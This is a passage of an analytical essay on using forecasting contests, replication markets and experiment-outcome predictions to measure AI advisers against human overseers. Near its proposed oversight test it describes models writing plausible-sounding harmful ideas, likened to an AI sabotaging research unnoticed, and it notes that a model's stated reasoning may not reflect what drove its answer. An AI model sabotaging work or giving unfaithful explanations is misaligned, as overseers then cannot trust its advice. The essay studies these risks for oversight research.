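In the first round, all ten teams would have scored better by giving every claim a 50% chance. Their forecasts almost completely failed to distinguish claims that would replicate from claims that wouldn't, and without that ability, any spread in the probabilities only adds calibration error. For example, someone who knows nothing about the claims and gives 30% to half of them and 70% to the other half can expect a score of 0.29. The teams did do better than random numbers between 0 and 1, which would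 score about 0.33.

The forecasts were much better in the second round. Claims that the teams gave high probabilities now replicated far more often than those they gave low ones, and the stated probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, a preprint, reports that median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and accuracy from 51% to 63%. It also reports that the top models now matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. The forecasts probably improved partly because teams could train on the first round's outcomes, which came from the same programme as the new claims. Seven of the teams were also new.

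In the third round, discrimination fell only a little, and the Center for Open Science thinks worse calibration accounts for more of the decline. The claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, and replicated less often than the SCORE claims that teams had trained on. The highest-rated claims replicated much less often than the teams' probabilities implied. Adding ten percentage points to every probability would by itself raise the Brier score by only about 0.01, but if claims scored at 90% replicate 60% of the time, the calibration error adds 0.09 to the average Brier score for those claims.

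With only 41 claims, though, the standard error of an average difference could be about 0.03, as with CASP's 41 complexes, so some teams may have scored above or below 0.25 by luck. The scores also make the teams look slightly better than they were, because each team could submit three sets of probabilities and only the best counted. After the second round, the Center for Open Science wrote that automated prediction would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be a workable way of evaluating research.

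The contest allowed language models, agents built on them, and other machine-learning methods. The Center for Open Science requires teams to publish descriptions of their methods at the end, but its reports on the three rounds compare scores without breaking them down by method, so readers can't tell from them whether the gains came from better language models or from statistical models with more training data.

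For oversight tests, the contest's schedule may be more useful than its scores. First-round teams submitted by 31 October, and the organisers planned to award prizes on 10 November. The gap could be this short because the replications were already finished but not yet published. The forecasters knew no more about the results than they would have before a new replication, but they were due to wait ten days instead of years.

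### Markets shared by people and AI agents

A market can also combine human and machine judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2023 experiment on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. The agents were small trading programs, much simpler than today's language-model agents, trained on 402 replications and given 41 features of each paper as input. Ninety-seven researchers took part. In each 12-hour market, each person had $25 to invest and each agent had $500.

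On their own, the agents priced all 30 claims above 60 cents, so they predicted that every claim would replicate. Seventeen did, so the agents were right about 17 claims, while the mixed markets were right about 16. The Brier scores computed from the final prices are 0.249 for the agents alone and 0.246 for the mixed markets, hardly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every claim. Chakravorti and colleagues emphasise that the mixed markets had a smaller average error than the agents in four of the six fields. They did, but the comparison is weak because each field had only five claims.

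Three fields also had markets without agents, which suggest how the agents may have affected prices. On six of the 15 claims, the price ended below 50 cents in the people-only market and above 50 cents in the mixed one. Four of those six claims failed to replicate. One of the four, a psychology claim, ended at 17 cents in the people-only market and 57 cents in the mixed one. If the agents caused these differences, their indiscriminate bets on replication outweighed some well-founded human doubt. An overseer who averages their own view with that of an adviser who says yes to everything runs the same risk.

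### Letting prices choose what to check

Since replications are expensive, a funder might want to use forecasts to decide which ones to run. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tested this on 41 online experiments in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They told 162 traders in advance that they would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the remaining 17. Of the top 12, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom 12. The market's Brier score of 0.188 met the Center for Open Science's target of 0.20, and a simple survey's score of 0.202 narrowly missed it. However, the traders had strong opinions about most of the tested studies, which makes it easier to distinguish those that will replicate from those that won't.

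Without the two random studies, traders would know that nobody would test the studies in the middle, so they would have no reason to price those studies carefully. A forecaster may also distort a forecast to avoid a check if the forecast affects whether the check happens.

For example, suppose a funder fines forecasters $100 times their Brier score, and a forecaster thinks a claim is 70% likely to replicate. If the funder is certain to replicate the claim, the forecaster expects to pay $21 after reporting 70% and $30 after reporting 40%, so the honest report costs less. Now suppose the funder replicates only claims with forecasts of at least 50%. Reporting 40% then costs nothing, because the funder won't replicate the claim and can't score the forecast.

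To restore honesty, the funder can check a random tenth of the low forecasts and multiply the fine on those by ten. The forecaster who reports 40% now has a one-in-ten chance of a fine that averages $300, which makes $30 again. More generally, if the funder checks a forecast $f$ with probability $q$ and divides the fine by $q$, then

$$\text{expected fine}=q\times\frac{100\,\mathbb{E}[(f-o)^2]}{q}=100\,\mathbb{E}[(f-o)^2]$$

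If a contract's payout is divided by the probability that the study will be checked, that probability cancels out of the expected payout. This works even if the probability depends on the forecast, as long as it is never zero. In the experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues, a study in the middle group had a 2-in-17 chance of selection, so its contracts had to pay 8.5 times as much as they would if the study were certain to be checked.

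The same method could help people supervise an AI with only a few expensive checks, but it has drawbacks. Fines become rare and large, which may matter to people who dislike risk and would make the feedback noisier when training an AI. The forecaster also must not be able to guess which questions the funder will check. In SCORE, a forecaster could have guessed that a cheap online experiment was more likely to be replicated than one that needs special equipment. For the same reason, accuracy on the claims that SCORE replicated may not carry over to the thousands it didn't.

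### How reliable a replication is

A replication can be wrong too. It may miss a real effect because its sample is too small, or find one by chance that does not exist. Suppose half of the claims in a set are true, and replicators confirm 80% of the true ones and 2.5% of the false ones. A forecaster who knew exactly which claims were true would predict only 89% of the outcomes correctly, and the best Brier score they could expect would be 0.09.

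Tyner and colleagues made their samples large enough that the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original one. But real effects are often much smaller than published ones, which lowers the chance of detecting them. Replication Index describes two interpretations of a 50% replication rate. Most of the original effects may exist but be small, so that many failed replications failed to detect a real effect, or many of the original claims may be false. Forecasters could predict every outcome correctly and still disagree about which interpretation is right.

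Random errors of this kind add noise, which can be averaged out by testing more claims. Differences between the replication and the original study are harder to deal with. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama to provoke a political reaction in its participants. Replicators today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice rests on an assumption about why the original effect occurred, and if that assumption is wrong, the replication tests a different claim.

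Whether a study counts as replicated also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 29% to 75%. Part of that range comes from lenient definitions that count the original evidence as well as the new data. Even definitions that give similar totals can classify individual studies differently. Holzmeister and colleagues counted 14 successes among their 26 replications by statistical significance, and 15 by whether the new effect size was compatible with the original. The two definitions gave different results for nine studies. By the compatibility definition, six of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated, compared with nine of the 12 with the lowest. This is partly because a small, imprecise original study is compatible with almost any later result.

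The traders had bet on significance, so this doesn't make their forecasts wrong. But an overseer who relied on their prices to find studies with accurate effect sizes would have picked the worse group.

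## Predicting the results of experiments

Forecasters of replications, such as those in SCORE, judge published results. A person who supervises AI research will more often have to judge an experiment that nobody has run, and decide whether it deserves the computing time. Several studies have asked language models to make this kind of judgment, and most include human forecasts for comparison. The comparison measures the capability gap between the model, as a possible adviser, and the person, as a possible overseer, but it doesn't test oversight itself, because the people made their forecasts without the model's advice.

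### Which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods from AI conference papers and asked which one had performed better. A question might describe two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training and name three benchmarks. The right answer was the method that did better on more of them. A language model summarised each method without its results, and human checkers corrected or removed faulty examples, which left 1,585 test questions.

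The main system was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with extra training on 6,000 older pairs. It could search for papers published before June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends. In every test pair, at least one of the methods appeared after that date, so the results were newer than the model's training data, though anyone who had read the paper already knew them.

The system answered 77% of the questions correctly. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description is too harsh, because they asked the model each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and gave credit only if both answers were right. Guessing at random each time would score only 25%. If GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent answers to, say, 30% of the questions, it would have been right on about 74% of the rest. Some of the improvement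 to 77% may therefore come from greater consistency instead of better judgment.

For comparison with the system, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged 45 of the pairs. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes per judgment. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. Using only the most accurate expert on each topic raises the human score to 60%, but those experts could be identified only after the judgments were scored.

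Wen and colleagues looked for superficial cues that the system might be using. They added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and the system remained accurate. They also had a language model suggest features that distinguished the ideas the system preferred, such as being more mathematical or more specialised. On average across the 289 features they tested, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature was more prominent in the winning idea, and 68.5% when it was not. A system that relied entirely on one such feature would have failed almost completely in the second case. The gap of 13 points still suggests that the system relies partly on some of these features, which Wen and colleagues say they can't rule out.

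A stronger check against memorised results used ideas that were not on the internet. An earlier study had collected 35 ideas for prompting language models, about half from an AI agent and the rest from NLP researchers. Other researchers then spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The system had to predict whether each idea or its baseline would do better, and 33 pairs remained after Wen and colleagues removed ties. The test was blind for the model, which could not have seen the results, but not necessarily for the experimenters, since Chenglei Si had worked on both studies. The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%). Coin tosses would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the system's skill carries over to unpublished work.

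An overseer would also want to know why the system prefers an idea, but the most accurate systems give no reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy was only 48%. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) had more success with a much smaller model. It reached 77.1% when it gave only a verdict and 71.35% when it also gave reasons, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Their main training and test sets cover the same years, so these results don't test whether the model can predict later research. The version with reasons learned partly by reinforcement learning, which favours reasoning that ends in the right verdict, so a convincing explanation from such a model may not be what produced its answer.

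### How much a change will help

Knowing which of two ideas is better doesn't tell an overseer whether either is worth running. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, therefore asked models to predict each experiment's score. To create the experiments, three language models proposed changes to working solutions from eight old contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, then wrote the code and ran it. For half of the ideas, the models were told to make the score worse with a change that a competent researcher might propose in good faith.

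Five models then predicted the new scores from the existing code, the description of the idea and the code for the change. Bansal and colleagues started with 288 ideas and kept 269 after removing failed runs and unusable predictions. The ideas were new, so there were no published results for the models to have been trained on. But the contests are public, and the models may well have been trained on accounts of what worked in them.

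In one contest, for example, programs predict which requests for a free pizza on an internet forum succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 suggested telling the program whether the giver's name was known, which nearly gives away the answer. The score rose by 2.75 times the standard deviation of score changes in that contest. Claude Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96 standard deviations, either by working out what the name implied or by remembering the contest. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had predicted a fall.

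| Model | Right about direction | $R^2$ | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

$R^2$ is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so it is 1 when the two lie on a straight line and 0 when they are uncorrelated. It also shows how much a model could help someone choose among many ideas. If the changes follow a bell curve, the idea that a model ranks first has, on average, a fraction $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's advantage over the average idea. For Opus 5.5 this fraction is 70%. Among 12 ideas, the best would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the one Opus ranks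 first about 1.1.

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that every model underestimates the size of changes. When an idea improved the score by one unit, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted 0.61. But any honest forecaster with incomplete knowledge would show this pattern, because the largest changes tend to be those in which something unforeseen also helped. An overseer sees the prediction first and needs to know what usually follows it. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives that figure. It follows from the other two, since the slopes of the two regression lines multiply to $R^2$:

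$$\text{actual per unit predicted}=\frac{R^2}{\text{predicted per unit actual}}$$

For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80. When it predicted an improvement of one unit, the real improvement averaged about 0.8 units, so an overseer should reduce the models' predictions.

Accuracy also varied greatly between contests. GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another, so a good record on one kind of problem would have been a poor reason to trust it on the next. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were too optimistic about their own ideas, which is reassuring for anyone who wants a model to review its own proposals. They ran each idea only once, so luck in training accounts for an unknown part of the errors. They also had no human forecasters, so the capability gap is unknown.

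### Natural and social science

Results in the natural sciences have proved much harder to predict. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements. Some questions are multiple-choice, while others ask for an explanation or a number. A separate group of experts, about three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields.

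The models were right on 14% to 26% of the questions and the experts on about 20%. These scores are low even for such varied questions. Two-fifths were multiple-choice, with three or four options each, so someone who guessed on those and left the rest blank would get roughly 10% of all the questions right. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions, nearly every model became less accurate. A two-choice test like Wen and colleagues' may likewise make a model look more useful than it would be if it had to produce the prediction itself.

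Sehwag and colleagues guarded against memorised answers by using only papers published after March 2025 and turning off web search. As in the main test by Wen and colleagues, the results were public but newer than the training data. A single cut-off date is a weak safeguard for 15 models, though, because any model trained on later data could have seen some of the papers. The low scores suggest that any such exposure didn't help much.

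Models seem to do better in social science, where their training data contain a lot of writing by the kind of people who take part in the experiments. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. A typical experiment compares the answers of people who were shown a message with those of people who weren't. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a series of imaginary Americans in each condition, and took the difference between the average answers as its predicted effect.

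The predictions were about as accurate as the average of human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predictions and the real effects. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. If the model had been recalling published results, it would have done worse on these experiments, whose results were known only to the people who had run them. This check matters for studies like *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), which reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from the published economics literature, because a model may remember published findings.

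Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be much too large or too small. If three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 have a perfect correlation with the truth. In an account of the study, Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology reports that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. This wouldn't mislead an overseer choosing the best of several messages, but it could mislead one deciding whether any of them was worth paying for. The overseer could correct the overestimates by halving the predictions, but only after seeing enough real results to learn that halving was right.

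In a second collection of 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower, but GPT-4 was again about as accurate as experts' pooled forecasts. Bickley adds that combining human and model forecasts gave better predictions than either alone, so the people must have known something that GPT-4 missed. An overseer who simply deferred to a model like this would lose that knowledge.

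### Knowing which predictions to trust

Sehwag and colleagues also asked the models and the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their ratings of confidence and difficulty were little better guides to their accuracy.

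This can matter more to an overseer than average accuracy. Suppose a laboratory is considering 100 experiments, and an adviser predicts the result of each. Acting on a prediction gains one point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong, and ignoring it scores zero. An adviser who is right 26% of the time, regardless of stated confidence, is worthless, because acting on all 100 predictions would lose 48 points and the overseer cannot pick out the correct ones.

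Another adviser is right only 20% of the time but marks 20 of its 100 predictions as reliable. Of the marked predictions, 16 are right, compared with only four of the other 80. These are roughly the experts' figures, simplified to two levels. The overseer gains 12 points by acting only on the marked predictions. The first adviser would need to be right 56% of the time to produce the same gain.

The models' own ratings were nearly useless, but the models were more accurate on questions that the experts rated as predictable. A person who can't predict a result better than the model may therefore still be able to tell when the model's prediction deserves attention. The raters were specialists, however, and a less knowledgeable overseer might not be able to do the same. Part of the effect may also come from the question format, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right and the experts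 may have rated them as more predictable for that reason.

Models' confidence does sometimes track their accuracy. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* describes a study in which both models and experts were right more often when they were more confident. That task was easier because, as Wen and colleagues explain, it involved picking which of two versions of a published abstract had the real results, and even a small model could exceed 80% after some training. How confidence is measured may also matter. Sehwag and colleagues relied on ratings that the models stated in words, and models' internal probabilities may be more informative. They also tested models from 2025 and earlier, so their finding may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

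### A possible oversight test

The experiments by Bansal and colleagues could be turned into an oversight test, because a model can easily write new ideas and each run takes at most 15 minutes. The following design is a proposal.

The overseers could be programmers with little experience of machine learning. Each would read an idea and the current code, then estimate how likely the change is to improve the score by at least a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers would set that threshold in advance from earlier runs, since smaller differences in score may be luck. An adviser that has also seen the new code would then argue for or against running the experiment, as decided by a coin toss, and the overseer would estimate again. After that, the researchers would run the experiment several times with different random seeds.

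The ideas written to make the score worse would be especially useful, because their descriptions give the reasons a sincere supporter would give, much as an AI would if it wanted to sabotage a research project unnoticed. The researchers could count how often overseers approve such ideas before and after hearing from the adviser. They would still need to run every idea, because the proposing models were often wrong about their own ideas. The score improved with 15% of the changes that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 intended to be harmful, and with 27% of Kimi K3's.

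The same test could show whether an adviser's confidence helps overseers. Half of them would see the adviser's probability for each question, and the other half would see only its argument. If the probabilities are informative, the first group should follow the adviser more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

Running 400 ideas three times each would take at most 300 hours on one machine. The researchers would need new ideas, because Bansal and colleagues have released theirs and later models may train on them. They would also need more than eight contests to keep the questions reasonably independent. The small scale of these problems is a harder limitation. Choosing what to try in a frontier training run matters far more, but testing overseers on such choices would take weeks of computing for each answer.

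## Live forecasting contests between people and AI

Two contests on future events, ForecastBench and a series run by Metaculus, include human forecasters, unlike the study by Bansal and colleagues. They collect probabilities from people and AI systems before anybody knows the answers, so they directly measure the gap in forecasting ability. In 2024 the best human forecasters were clearly ahead. By late 2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up, so researchers who want an AI adviser to be better informed than the overseer now have to recruit less skilled people as overseers.

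### How the contests work

ForecastBench takes its questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting platforms, and five are public datasets on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict. According to Karger and colleagues, ForecastBench releases a new set of questions every two weeks and gives AI developers 24 hours to answer. The sets originally had 1,000 questions, partly so that nobody could answer them all by hand in that time. On market questions, entrants also see a recent market price.

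People take part much less often than AI systems. In July 2024, ForecastBench put 200 of its questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with consistently excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It used each group's median answer as its forecast. AI systems entered since then have answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it takes the entrant's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative result means that the entrant beat the market.

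Metaculus avoids this adjustment by giving people and AI the same questions. As Metaculus' *FutureEval* explains, developers enter automated forecasters, or bots, in a main tournament that repeats every four months, and professional forecasters answer some of the questions. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) describes the spring 2026 tournament, which scored 173 bots. A typical question was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. The bots had 90 minutes for each question. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus had chosen for their records on its site, had three days for each question they answered. The professionals could discuss the question and see one another's forecasts, but they couldn't see the bots' forecasts, and the bots couldn't see theirs.

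Metaculus then pools the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. To choose the bots, Metaculus uses only the questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team by being lucky on the questions that decide the comparison. The score for each question is

$$100\,\ln\frac{\text{probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome}}{\text{probability the professional team gave to it}}$$

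An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%.

### From a clear human lead to a tie

In 2024, superforecasters beat the best language model on ForecastBench (p < 0.001). The best models roughly matched the public's median forecast. Professional forecasters on Metaculus also outperformed the models, and stayed ahead until at least mid-2025.

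| Metaculus tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The bots appear to get worse during the first year, even though language models were improving. However, the intervals are so wide that a constant deficit of 15 points would fit all four early results, though it would not fit the two from 2026.

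Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest difference. This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which we used to calculate the table's last interval. The result is a statistical tie, but either team could really be ahead by about six points, which is still much less than the professionals' lead in spring 2025.

Selection and pooling also explain part of the bot team's success. When professionals and bots competed as individuals in the summer tournament, professionals took the first four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots would have trailed the professionals by 12 points, a much wider gap than for the team of the ten best bots. Someone with many AI advisers would therefore do better to find a few good ones than to average them all.

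The Metaculus Cup is an open contest that ranks people and bots on one leaderboard. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who has been working with an AI forecasting company, reports that a bot led on 20 August 2026 and that bots held five of the top ten places. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems finished first and second in September. No AI had won the Cup before. These rankings are weaker evidence than the team comparison, because a forecaster needs some luck to finish first among hundreds.

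### The dispute over ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark, which the institute runs. AI systems had caught up on dataset questions in May. On market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events, a system from the company Cassi AI now ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters. Across both kinds of question, the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

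Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the announcement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in whether AI can match them. It wrote that language models had not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it acknowledged the sample was small. It also cited the large leads of Metaculus' professional forecasters, but results from the 2026 tournaments have superseded that evidence. Its stronger objection is that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024.

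*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, shows how little evidence there is on how well people forecast market questions. Only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered had resolved by August 2026. On these, their Brier score was 0.017 lower than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi answered a different set of questions, and its score was 0.022 lower than the market's. The difference of 0.005 between these two margins is much too small for 57 questions to detect.

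The comparison also assumes that markets are about as hard to beat now as in 2024. If traders have started using AI forecasts, prices may have become more accurate, and a system that beats them today may be better than its score suggests. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would again compare people and current AI systems on the same questions.

Market prices also make it hard to measure what an adviser knows, because an adviser who sees the price can score well by copying it. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. On ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores about 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the benchmark's own simple forecasters typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

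An oversight experiment should therefore show the market price to both the adviser and the overseer, or to neither. If only the adviser sees it, much of the measured capability gap may come from the traders' knowledge.

### Who could serve as an overseer

Professionals and superforecasters no longer fit the sandwiching design, at least on questions like these, because a typical AI adviser would not be more accurate than they are. Bowman and colleagues left out two participants for a similar reason.

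Members of the public can still serve as overseers who forecast less accurately than the AI. On ForecastBench's leaderboard in October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better), while the public's median forecast ranked below many of the models. Systems that have since matched the superforecasters should therefore be ahead of the public by at least 0.02. Individual overseers would probably be further behind, because the median of a group is usually more accurate than a typical member.

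A difference of 0.02 in Brier score is larger than it sounds, because even a forecaster who knew every true probability would not score zero. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, that forecaster would average 0.167, while one who knew nothing and always answered 50% would score 0.25. A difference of 0.02 is about a quarter of the 0.083 between them.

Professionals could still benefit from an adviser who is merely as good as they are. For any two forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$ of an outcome $o$,

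$$\left(\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}-o\right)^2=\frac{(f_1-o)^2+(f_2-o)^2}{2}-\frac{(f_1-f_2)^2}{4}$$

If two equally accurate forecasters differ by 20 percentage points on every question, averaging their forecasts improves the score by 0.01. The professional and bot teams on Metaculus did disagree. In spring 2026, the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin.

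Overseers can average their first forecasts with the adviser's without judging when the adviser is right. To show that they can judge this, an experiment would have to compare their final forecasts with that average as well as with their first forecasts.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability $p$ of every event, and another is always off by $e$, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. On a question with outcome $o$, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by

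$$D=(p+e-o)^2-(p-o)^2=e^2+2e(p-o)$$

The event happens with probability $p$, so the last term averages out to zero and the expected difference is $e^2$, or 0.01 for an error of 0.1. On any single question, the last term is usually much larger in magnitude than this difference. Its variance is $4e^2p(1-p)$, and $p(1-p)$ averages 1/6 when true probabilities are spread evenly. For an error of 0.1, the standard deviation of $D$ is therefore about 0.082, eight times the expected difference.

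With $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the average is $0.082/\sqrt{n}$. The true difference equals two standard errors when $n$ is about 267. With 267 questions, a contest would still find a significant difference only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. To have an 80% chance of finding it, a contest needs about 520 questions. If the second forecaster is off by only 0.05, both question counts are four times as large.

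In shorter contests, the worse forecaster often wins. With 50 questions, a forecaster who is always off by 0.1 would beat a perfect one about 19% of the time, and one who is always off by 0.065 would win 29% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a simulation in which a noisy forecaster whose forecasts differed from the perfect ones by 6.5% won a 50-question contest 24% of the time.

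In practice, both forecasters are imperfect, which makes comparing them even harder. Suppose an overseer is always off by 0.15 and an adviser by 0.10, and their errors are unrelated in direction. The capability gap is 0.15² − 0.10² = 0.0125, which is larger than in the first example. But the two now disagree more, so luck affects the difference between their scores more. A contest would need about 555 questions for the gap to equal two standard errors.

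All these figures assume independent questions. Two forecasters who disagree about whether a ceasefire will last will probably disagree in the same direction on every question that depends on it, and a single event will then decide who was right on all of them. If questions come in groups of $m$, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of questions has to grow by a factor of

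$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

For groups of ten questions with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which raises the 520 questions to about 1,460. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight in its bot rankings for this reason. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters made all their forecasts at one time, and up to eight forecasts may concern the same data series at different horizons. Their 521 resolved dataset forecasts therefore provide less evidence than 521 independent ones would.

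### Writing and resolving questions automatically

Finding many varied questions is a lot of work for human editors, so researchers at FutureSearch tried to automate it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, they started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access read each text and drafted questions about what might happen next, and other agents added precise rules for resolving them. A third group of agents rejected any draft that seemed trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve. This filtering and the removal of duplicates left 1,499 of the 14,073 drafts.

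Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the automated questions and judged 12 to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 25 to be trivial or uninteresting. From a separate check of 100 questions, FutureSearch estimates that about 3.9% have to be annulled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The 95% interval is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the automated questions may be no better than the human ones. One question could not be settled because the US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the necessary data. For two others, the named source never published such data.

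AI agents also resolved the questions. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 was added when they disagreed. In the same sample of 100, an expert found two outcomes recorded the wrong way round and two questions that the agents should have annulled. FutureSearch estimates the error rate at 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The Gemini agents relied too heavily on short search-result summaries and on their own would not have annulled any questions.

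Errors like these can make differences in skill look smaller. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 80%. With correct resolutions, the first has an expected advantage of 0.01. If 2% of outcomes are recorded incorrectly, such events will appear to happen only 88.4% of the time, and the advantage will fall by about a third, to 0.0068. Asking more questions won't correct this.

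Using the same model to make forecasts and resolve questions can also introduce bias. Gemini 3 Pro had a better Brier score on this set than GPT-5, 0.134 against 0.149. If it misread a question the same way when forecasting and when resolving it, it would get credit for a wrong forecast. There is no evidence that this happened often, but in an oversight experiment it would make an adviser look more reliable than it was.

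Human checks would catch many of these errors, but they took an average of 13 minutes per question, or about 325 hours for the whole set. Researchers with less time could check the questions on which the overseer and adviser disagreed most, since an error there would distort the comparison most. They can choose those questions before the outcomes are known, so the choice can't favour either side.

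## Using past events and next-day questions to shorten the wait

Developing an oversight method takes many rounds of trial and correction, and on live questions every round includes a wait for the answers. If researchers revise a method only after each batch of questions resolves, a 90-day horizon allows about four revisions a year and a one-day horizon allows 365. With a 90-day horizon, starting a new batch every day eventually produces daily results, but each result is for a version of the method that is already 90 days old, so ten successive improvements still take about two and a half years.

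Researchers can shorten the wait for answers by running backtests, which ask about past events, or by asking only about events that will be settled by the next day. Most research on both methods concerns AI forecasters without an overseer. But the same problems would arise in an oversight test, because leaked information about the outcome makes an adviser look better informed than it would be on a live question.

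### Questions that give away the answer

Knowing that a backtest question has already resolved can reveal its answer. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows the backtest is taking place in 2025 can safely answer "no", because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by then. Similarly, if a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 has already resolved, the answer must be "yes", because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2036.

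Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew the date by which all the dataset's questions had resolved. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

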